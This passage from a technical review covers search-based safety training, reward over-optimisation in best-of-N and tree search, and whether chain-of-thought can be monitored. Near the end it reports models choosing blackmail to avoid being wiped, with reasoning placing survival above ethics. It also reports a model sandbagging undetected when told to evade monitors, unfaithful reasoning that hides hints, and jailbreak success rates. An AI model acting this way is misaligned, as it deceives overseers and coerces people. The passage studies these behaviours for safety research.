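| Original | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary DPO on whole responses | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| STAIR, format training only | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR, round 1 | 0.70 | 58.0% | 34.5% | 86.8% |
| STAIR, round 2 | 0.80 | 69.0% | 36.2% | 87.3% |
| STAIR, round 3 | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

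Ordinary DPO made the model somewhat safer but much less helpful. STAIR improved both safety and helpfulness, which is unusual because safety training often reduces general ability. Asking the original model to reason step by step, without any training, lowered its StrongReject score slightly, to 0.38, so reasoning alone doesn't explain STAIR's improvement.

Format training, which involves no search, produced about half of the gain on StrongReject. For Qwen2 7B it produced about three-quarters, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.74 before the search rounds took it to 0.85. Format training trained the models on thousands of examples of careful reasoning from GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

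The search rounds clearly helped, but it is less clear which part of them did. After one round, Llama scored 0.70 with step-level pairs and 0.67 with pairs of whole responses, while fine-tuning on good whole responses lowered its score to 0.62. This supports training on steps, although the advantage over whole-response pairs is small. However, all three datasets came from the same search trees. None of STAIR's ablations (tests that remove or replace one component) compares the trees with independently sampled responses, so the experiments can't show that MCTS was necessary.

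Repetition had a larger effect. The model reached 0.88 after three rounds, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on data from all the prompts in a single round. The adversarial prompts introduced in the later rounds therefore don't explain the improvement by themselves. Searching again with an improved model seems to produce better training data, as it did for Xie, Goyal and colleagues on commonsense questions.

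The results give less information about unnecessary refusals, because STAIR used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect excessive caution. The nearest substitute is InfoFlow, a test of judgment about private information. STAIR attributes another safety method's poor score on InfoFlow partly to that method refusing harmless questions. STAIR's own score fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third on Llama, and from 0.86 to 0.76 between the last two rounds on Qwen. Some of the later safety gains may therefore have come from greater caution.

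### Reusing the trees while answering

The values in the trees can also be used to train an evaluator. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 70,000 pairs, most of them partial solutions at the same depth and the rest complete responses. They trained a process reward model to give the better one in each pair a higher score. The partial solutions didn't need to share a parent, because the evaluator must compare different lines of reasoning.

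Best-of-N and beam search each raised Llama's StrongReject score by about 0.06 and its AlpacaEval win rate by more than three points, using roughly eight times the computation of a single answer. Beam search reached a StrongReject score of 0.94, the same as Claude 3.5, the strongest commercial model in the comparison. Newer models have since replaced all those tested. The experiment shows that modest search with this evaluator can make answers safer, although a later system, SAFFRON, produced contrary evidence about search guided by process reward models.

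### From single answers to agents and images

Search agents are models that look up documents over several turns before answering. (This document search is separate from tree search.) Each query can look harmless even when the final answer is harmful, so training only on final answers can miss the step where the model went wrong. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used MCTS to find such steps.

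Their search reverses STAIR's goal by giving high scores to sequences of actions that lead the agent to a harmful answer, because those sequences expose weaknesses. To save computation, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, estimates the risk of each intermediate action, while the search passes the final answer's score back up the tree. For each sequence that ends badly, the agent's own model writes safer replacements for the first risky action, the action after it and the final answer. Each replacement and its original form a preference pair with a shared history, although the search itself found only the original.

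Unlike STAIR, COMPASS has an ablation that replaces the search. It trained Qwen2.5 7B on similar amounts of data from unguided sequences, standard MCTS and its own version of MCTS. The table averages the share of harmful answers over three safety benchmarks and the share of exactly correct answers over three sets of ordinary questions.

| Source of training sequences | Harmful answers | Correct answers |
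|---|---|---|
| Agent before training | 52.1% | 28.4% |
| Unguided sequences | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| Standard MCTS | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 35.3% |

Most of the improvement in safety came without tree search, but search reduced the rate of harmful answers by a further 7 to 10 percentage points. This is better evidence for tree search than STAIR provides, although Shen and colleagues don't report how much computation the unguided version used. Generating data with standard MCTS took 23.8 GPU hours, compared with 15.7 for COMPASS.

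The agent gave harmful answers 26% of the time when trained on pairs from the final answers only, compared with 18% when the pairs covered intermediate actions. Fine-tuning on the safe replacements without any rejected actions produced the fewest harmful answers, about 13%, but correct answers fell to 26%, below the untrained agent's rate.

These figures depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini classified 18.0% of COMPASS's answers as harmful, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 27.8% as harmful. COMPASS had the lowest rate of the six systems under both judges, so its lead is more reliable than the exact rates. The six didn't include the ablated versions, such as the one fine-tuned only on safe replacements.

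*VisuoAlign* (Li, Zhao and Liu, 2025) applied MCTS to models that accept images as well as text. The search produces 10,000 safe reasoning sequences, rather than preference pairs, for fine-tuning. The reward is a weighted sum of safety and how well the answer performs the task. Unlike STAIR's product, a sum can rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for the task totals 1.1, while a refusal that scores 0.9 and 0.1 totals 1.0.

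On one benchmark, adversarial requests succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 7B at a rate of 0.78 before training and 0.33 with the full method. Replacing MCTS with random sampling raised the rate to 0.55. This result also favours tree search, but the measurements are hard to interpret. The paper reports a separate safety rate, and for the original model the two rates add up to 1, as they should if every answer is either safe or a success for the attacker. For the full method they add up to 1.25, and the paper doesn't define the rates precisely enough to explain the overlap. The full method also checks for risk while answering, which adds 1.2 seconds per question.

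### Training on written policies instead

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 with its o-series reasoning models, also trains a model to reason about safety before answering, but it doesn't build a tree. A capable reasoning model receives a request and written safety policies, reasons about which rules apply, and decides whether to refuse. The developers then train on this reasoning so that the model can apply the policies when they aren't in the prompt. They follow this with reinforcement learning.

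At this stage, STAIR learns which steps tend to lead to answers that the model itself rates as safe, without using a written policy. This requires millions of rollouts, but the starting model doesn't have to be good at reasoning. Deliberative alignment needs a strong reasoning model and a good set of rules, but people can read, debate and change those rules, whereas STAIR's trees depend on the model's own ratings of what is safe.

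Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce deliberative alignment on two open reasoning models about the same size as their own, using policies that OpenAI's o1-preview drafted and they edited. The better of the two was a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Its score on ordinary harmful requests rose from 0.56 to 0.98, close to STAIR's 1.00. Its average on the two adversarial versions rose from 0.33 to 0.58, well below STAIR's 0.88.

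The reproduction left out the reinforcement learning stage and used much weaker models, so it isn't a fair test of OpenAI's method. The researchers list both differences as possible reasons for the result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, because the two approaches started from different models and trained on different reasoning. In separate, later work on deliberative alignment, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in the trained models to their base models and uses this to make the trained models safer while they answer.

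## Does more search make answers safer, or exploit the evaluator?

A search that considers more answers is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find a harmful one that the evaluator overrates, so extra computation can make responses worse. Search can also use so much computation on scoring that plain sampling would have done better.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

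Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's answers to a request is harmful, and the evaluator gives that kind of answer its top score. A user who gets one sample sees a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. Under best-of-N, the user sees a harmful answer whenever any of the N samples is harmful, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. That is about 10% with 100 samples and 63% with 1,000, although neither the model nor the evaluator has changed.

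This can happen even if the evaluator ranks all harmless answers correctly. Suppose the quality of those answers is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a harmful answer counts as 0. The average quality of the selected answer is then 0.999^N · N/(N + 1), which is the chance that no sample is harmful times the average quality of the best of N harmless answers.

| Samples (N) | Harmful answer selected | Average quality | ln N − (N − 1)/N |
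|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 2.47 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 | 5.91 |

Average quality peaks at 31 samples, but the risk of a harmful answer rises from the start. If a harmful answer counted as −10 instead of 0, the best number of samples would be 9. The number that maximizes average quality can therefore be too large for safety.

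The last column is an upper bound on how far best-of-N can move from the base model, measured by KL divergence. To derive it, give every answer a percentile u according to its score, so that the base model's answers are uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N samples then has density N·u^(N−1), and

KL = ∫ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The calculation treats every answer as having a negligible probability of its own. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general only a bound. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-N can at most always return the same one, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69.

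The bound grows by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase in N. But it limits only the overall change, not which answers become more likely. With 1,000 samples, the harmful answer in the example is 632 times as likely as before.

### How true quality rises and falls

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall when a verifier chose among too many solutions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate smaller proxy reward models. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

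For best-of-N, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

with α and β fitted to each proxy. (This β is unrelated to the one in the reward-weighted distribution.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, R peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is about 150 samples. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 samples and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

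Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger generator gained less from selection but did not over-optimise more.

Ordinary noise can't explain a falling gold score. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance as quality. If an answer scores two points above average, its expected quality is then only one point above average. That is still an improvement, and selecting harder keeps helping. For quality to fall, the errors must be different among the highest-scoring answers, as in the example of the harmful answer.

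*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its updated law explains 97 to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-N and for reweighting the model's distribution by reward. In both studies the gold standard is a reward model, so the curves measure disagreement between two reward models and may not reveal errors they share.

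### Finding the point to stop

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The paper compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores. It can adjust N, or the parameter λ in soft best-of-N, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. A large λ approximates ordinary best-of-N, and λ = 0 makes every answer equally likely.

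In a synthetic test, the researchers made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. A well-chosen λ raised average true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards. They also trained small proxies on preferences labelled by a larger reward model. Where a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting left the base model unchanged.

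HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true reward has at most one peak or trough as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 41% of the time with one sample, 63% with four, 30% with 20 and almost always with 1,000. So a peak found by gradually increasing N may not be the best setting.

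Rare failures are a bigger practical problem for safety. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a calibration set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, which would leave the algorithm with no evidence of the danger.

### QAlign: more computation, same target

In best-of-N, the same number sets both how much computation to use and how strongly to favour the reward. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, separate the two. Their method, QAlign, aims for the reward-weighted distribution that guided decoding also approximates, with β chosen in advance:

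1. The model writes a response.
2. The program picks a random position in the response, keeps the text before it, and has the model rewrite the rest.
3. The program accepts the new version with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · L_old/L_new), where r is the reward and L the length. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The program then takes a vote among the versions it has collected. For open-ended writing, it returns the version whose wording overlaps most with the others.

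If the lengths are equal, the program always accepts an improvement. With β = 1, it also has a 37% chance of accepting a version that scores one point lower, which keeps it from simply climbing to the highest score.

The earlier request about a noisy neighbour shows why this converges. The model wrote a harassment plan (reward 0) with probability 0.8 and sensible advice (reward 2) with probability 0.2. Assume the responses are equally long and each rewrite starts from the beginning. From the plan, the program moves to the advice in 20% of steps. From the advice, the model proposes the plan 80% of the time and the program accepts it 13.5% of the time, so it moves back in 10.8% of steps. The moves balance when the advice makes up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.108) ≈ 65% of the versions. This is the target share for β = 1, and running the program longer only brings the share closer to it.

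Best-of-N would return the advice 67% of the time with five samples, 89% with ten and almost always with 100. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions about the rewards, raising N is roughly the same as lowering β. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives an effective β of 0.73 with ten samples and 0.32 with 1,000.

The drift does no harm here because the reward is right. When the reward is wrong, a fixed target limits the damage, but how much it helps depends on the size of the error. If the one-in-1,000 harmful answer from the earlier example scores two points more than the other answers, and those all have the same reward, it makes up 0.7% of the target distribution with β = 1. If it scores ten points more, it makes up 96%, and extra computation brings QAlign closer to that bad target.

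Faria and Smith first tested QAlign with a reward model trained for mathematics and up to 4,096 solutions per problem from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On GSM8K, best-of-N was ahead for a while, but its error rate began to rise as computation grew. Plain voting stopped improving early. A vote weighted by reward did well up to about 900 TFLOP (trillion operations) and then fell behind. QAlign's error rate kept falling. On a version of GSM8K with altered questions, where the reward model was less reliable, QAlign needed a lot of computation just to match plain voting.

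The second test used a general reward model and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, with 1,024 solutions per question. Best-of-N began to worsen at a smaller budget than in the first test. The average covers five benchmarks, including the three shown.

| Method | MATH500 | TruthfulQA | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6% | 45.3% | 59.3% | 53.5% |
| Vote weighted by reward | 53.0% | 46.1% | 49.5% | 59.2% |
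| Plain vote | 49.4% | 43.7% | 72.6% | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 51.5% | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| Plain vote, DPO-trained model | 55.8% | 45.4% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

QAlign beat best-of-N by 13.6 points on average, but a plain vote with no reward model beat best-of-N by 8.8. Much of QAlign's advantage may therefore come from its final vote rather than its accept-or-reject rule. The DPO-trained model was also slightly better than QAlign on three of the five benchmarks. None of the benchmarks measured harmful responses, so the results are evidence about over-optimisation but not directly about safety.

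### More cautious ways to choose

Another approach is to distrust high scores that have little evidence behind them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the expected loss from best-of-N, compared with an ideal model, is at most roughly

C/N + √N · ε

if constants and logarithms are left out. C measures how rarely the base model writes the answers the ideal model would, and ε is the typical error of the reward model on the base model's own answers. The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, including those the reward model misjudges. With scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.1 for four samples and 0.5 for 100. This is a worst case, but the researchers also construct problems where the loss really does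 grow with √N.

The proposed alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, instead of exponentially. In the example with a ten-point error, the harmful answer's probability would be about 1.1% with β = 1, instead of 96%. β has a somewhat different meaning in the two rules, so the comparison shows only how differently they respond to extreme scores. In tests on GSM8K, the new rule's accuracy levelled off as N grew, while best-of-N's accuracy declined.

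In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly when a response is unusual, and they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512, using the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

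| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The small network had trained only on GSM8K responses. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward entirely worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse there. But familiarity may be a poor guide to safety, because if a model usually complies with some kind of harmful request, a harmful answer will be the familiar one.

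*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* shows how much the selection rule affects safety when the number of samples is fixed. With eight samples, choosing the response the model was most certain of raised the attack success rate by 46 to 87%, depending on the benchmark. Choosing the response whose internal representation was least similar to that of the original model, before safety training, lowered the attack success rate by 28 to 35%, but also reduced scores on ordinary questions by 8 to 11%. All percentages are relative to a single sample.

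Caution can lead to worse answers when the reward model is good. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that cautious rules can stop a search from finding outstanding answers, and that the right degree of caution depends on how the reward scores are distributed. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reports less reward hacking on mathematics problems and questions about images after calibrating the weights of several reward models.

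Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proving that a well-tuned version is optimal for win rate, which is how often a response beats one from another model. But win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing responses are. In the opening example, best-of-100 beats a single sample about 90% of the time, yet returns a harmful answer nearly 10% of the time.

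### Does tree search do better than best-of-N?

Tree search selects text by score at every level, so it has more opportunities to favour overrated text. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), a study of this bias in beam search, treats Gao's best-of-N experiments as searches of a tree with one level. If eight continuations are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is too high by an average of 1.4 standard deviations of the error.

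A more efficient search can make over-optimisation worse. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports higher rewards than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. However, it measures success by the same reward that guides the search, and over-optimisation inflates that reward.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, tested search directly on safety. They used attacks that get round a model's safety training and measured how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 still gave harmful responses. A 1-billion-parameter safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored the text. With about 90 TFLOP of computation, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time under best-of-N, 70% under beam search and 80% under what the paper calls MCTS. (The last method is DeAL, which looks ahead from candidate tokens.)

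These figures come from a 10% subset of one dataset, and no response was longer than 32 tokens. The exact rates the paper gives for this subset are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests about 32 prompts. With so few, a measured rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 34% to 66%. But a larger comparison gave the same ranking. It covered two datasets, still with a limit of 32 tokens, and gave every method about as much computation as best-of-32:

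| Method | Attacks succeed, Ai2 Refusals | Attacks succeed, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| DeAL | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Tree search made answers safer than no search. Its problem here was the computation it required, not over-optimisation. Increasing the number of continuations per state in beam search from two to four cut the attack success rate from 78% to 56%, but raised computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

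Qiu and colleagues attribute much of this computation to evaluator calls. For a 32-token response, a beam of four states that considers eight possible next tokens for each needs 4 × 8 × 32 = 1,024 scores, while best-of-32 needs 32. The evaluator is much smaller than the generator, but using it to score eight one-token continuations takes about as much computation as generating one token, even if it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text.

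The researchers also suggest that tree search does worse on safety because open-ended answers can't be chosen by vote. That doesn't explain why best-of-N did better, since it chose answers by score and didn't use a vote either.

Their own system, SAFFRON-1, keeps the beam search but replaces the evaluator with a multifurcation reward model. This model reads the text so far and scores every possible next token in one call, which would reduce the 1,024 calls in the example to 128. To train it, the researchers used Llama Guard to score about four million prefixes of existing conversations. For each prefix, the new model learned to predict the score the text would get once its actual next token was added. Most of its predictions were within one point of the original score, on a scale from −10 to 10.

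The program excludes tokens missing from the model's training data, because the model never learned useful scores for them. The program also stores the computation for text that several branches share. On the small subset, SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce the attack success rate to 40%, while best-of-N needed about 190.

Widening the SAFFRON-1 beam from one state to 64 steadily lowered the attack success rate from 82.7% to 33.6%, with no sign of over-optimisation. But 32 tokens may be too few to tell whether an answer that opens with a refusal goes on to comply. The paper also doesn't name the judge that decided whether an attack succeeded. If the judge makes the same mistakes as Llama Guard, the measured rate could fall without a matching gain in safety.

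### Why STAIR found no difference

In STAIR, best-of-N and beam search improved safety about equally. This conflicts with the SAFFRON results less than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues measured compute by counting the reasoning steps the model wrote and left out the evaluator. By that measure, best-of-8 uses the same compute as a beam of two states with four continuations each.

If a response has five steps of equal length, best-of-8 and beam search both write about 40 steps. If the evaluator rereads each candidate from the beginning, it reads 40 steps for best-of-8 and 8 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 120 for beam search. STAIR's evaluator is as large as its generator, so if reading and writing a step take the same computation, beam search needs 160 units and best-of-8 needs 80. With equal total computation, best-of-N might therefore have done better than beam search in STAIR too. If the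 evaluator saved its computation for the shared text instead of rereading it, the two methods would need about the same amount.

STAIR branches after whole reasoning steps, while SAFFRON-1 branches at every token. With an ordinary evaluator, token-level search needs many more evaluator calls for the same amount of text. A whole step is probably also easier to judge than a single token.

Training may also matter. STAIR's generator was trained to reason about risks, and its evaluator was trained on partial solutions from the same kind of model. Qiu and colleagues used a general chat model and a safety classifier, neither trained for tree search. STAIR also started from a score of 0.88 out of 1, which left little room for one search method to beat the other.

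The computation needed for evaluator calls is the best-supported explanation, because beam search overtook best-of-N when Qiu and colleagues reduced the number of calls. But their test also changed the evaluator's training and the storage of shared text, although best-of-N still lost when it had the same storage. Neither study varied branch size or prior training separately, so the effects of each remain untested.

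Neither study found that tree search with an ordinary process reward model beats best-of-N on safety. RAIN did beat best-of-500 on LLaMA 30B with the same model judging the answers, so tree search can have an advantage. A direct test would run STAIR's generator and evaluator with both token-sized and step-sized branches, count every evaluator call, and have an independent judge rate the full responses.

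## Does a visible tree of reasoning make a model easier to oversee?

A search tree consists of text that people can read. Yao and colleagues argue that tree of thoughts makes a model's decisions easier to interpret and gives people more opportunity to align them, because it expresses those decisions in ordinary language instead of token probabilities. They make this claim in a short broader-impact statement and report no experiment on it. They also warn there that a model that makes decisions more autonomously could help people cause harm.

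### What the tree records

A search log can contain every thought the model proposed, every score, and where the program dropped each branch. This helps a person find errors that don't show in the final answer. For example, a developer who sees GPT-4 rejecting valid but rare crossword words can give the evaluator a dictionary.

The log leaves out options the model never proposed, and it doesn't show why the model proposed or scored the others as it did. For example, GPT-4 correctly rejected 10, 13 and 13 in the Game of 24 but gave a weak argument for doing so, and something other than that argument may have produced the verdict.

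Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish three easily confused properties, which are visibility, faithfulness and monitorability. Reasoning is visible if someone can read it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a human or machine reader can detect it from the reasoning or the answer better than a simple baseline would. A tree makes more reasoning visible, but faithfulness and monitorability each need separate evidence.

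### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should refer to the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

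Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was only weakly related to model size. The table compares Sonnet's judgments with those from a second method that used keyword rules and sent unclear cases to three other models.

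| What the hint claims about the wrong answer | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

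The two methods disagree most about the professor's hint. The keyword rules accepted any chain that mentioned what the professor said, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the same answer independently would pass only the keyword test. Young also measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These rates are therefore poor estimates of a model's overall faithfulness, but both studies show that models often don't mention what influenced their answers.

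*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. Searching for the hint's words can therefore make faithful reasoning look unfaithful, or make a hint that had no effect look influential.

By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. An overseer who sees only the final answers would miss most of these mentions.

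Hint tests mainly detect reasoning that justifies an answer the model has already settled on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways reasoning can be unfaithful. First, the text may give the model room for computation that the words don't describe. Researchers test for this by altering steps and checking whether performance falls as expected. Second, the exact wording may carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the text should make the answers worse. A search program could run both tests easily, because it controls the text of every state it sends to the model.

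### Can a reader recognise bad reasoning?

Li, Ma and colleagues tested oversight of visible reasoning with 59 code-security tasks and three open-weight reasoning models. A jury of three OpenAI models was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the smallest model, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Across all three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

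In one case, a model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory before copying it. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but it was false, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. A search that used this jury as its evaluator would keep the branch containing the claim.

The task was hard but feasible. A second human expert with the same material agreed moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15. When the researchers required the jury to quote evidence from the code, it went to the other extreme and accepted almost nothing.

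OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. But this advantage may be shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in its reasoning, and the model was better aligned overall. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind also says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though still legible.

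### Branching as a way to measure influence

Branching can also help researchers find out which parts of the reasoning matter. They sample many continuations from one point and measure how the outcomes change, which doesn't require an evaluator to choose the best branch.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They picked ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For each sentence S, they did the following:

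1. They kept the reasoning before S and had the model write 100 continuations that included S.
2. They had it write another 100 continuations from just before S, which usually produced a different sentence, T.
3. They kept only the continuations in which T differed enough from S in meaning.
4. They compared the two sets of final answers.

The importance of S is the KL divergence

D[p(answer without S) ‖ p(answer with S)]

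which is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose 80% of the answers are right with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the wrong answers are the same. The importance is then 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38.

Sentences that set a plan or reconsider an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or calculated, although calculations were the most common type. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the answer is 19 because leading zeros don't count and the first 6 needs only three bits. The model's thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses this sentence's importance because the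 model hasn't yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measures how much later sentences attend to each sentence, and also finds that the model plans or reflects in many of the influential ones. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. Their main analysis covered only 20 solutions, and they did not formally examine how the model corrects errors. Error correction can hide a sentence's influence if the model makes the same point again later.

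*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by resampling repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the continuation. In its fictional scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers took 20 such responses from each model and resampled every sentence 100 times.

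Some of the reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Their removal hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more influence. The most alarming sentence in a log may therefore be a useful warning even if it didn't cause the behaviour. Macar and colleagues caution that this result doesn't rule out a self-preservation motive, since a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

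They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. Inserting handwritten objections to blackmail, or sentences from other contexts, had little effect. Choosing a similar objection from the model's own continuations had a larger effect, and for some types of objection eliminated the blackmail. This favours steering by search over editing the reasoning by hand, at least in scenarios like this one.

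### Small biases in many steps

Macar and colleagues used the same technique to find out how an unmentioned hint influences a model's answer. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they selected one chain that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the chain, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

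The more sentences the researchers kept, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", and it supports the objection that a chain can omit the hint and still be a real part of how the model reached its answer. An evaluator that scores one step at a time may also miss this bias, because there may be no single false step.

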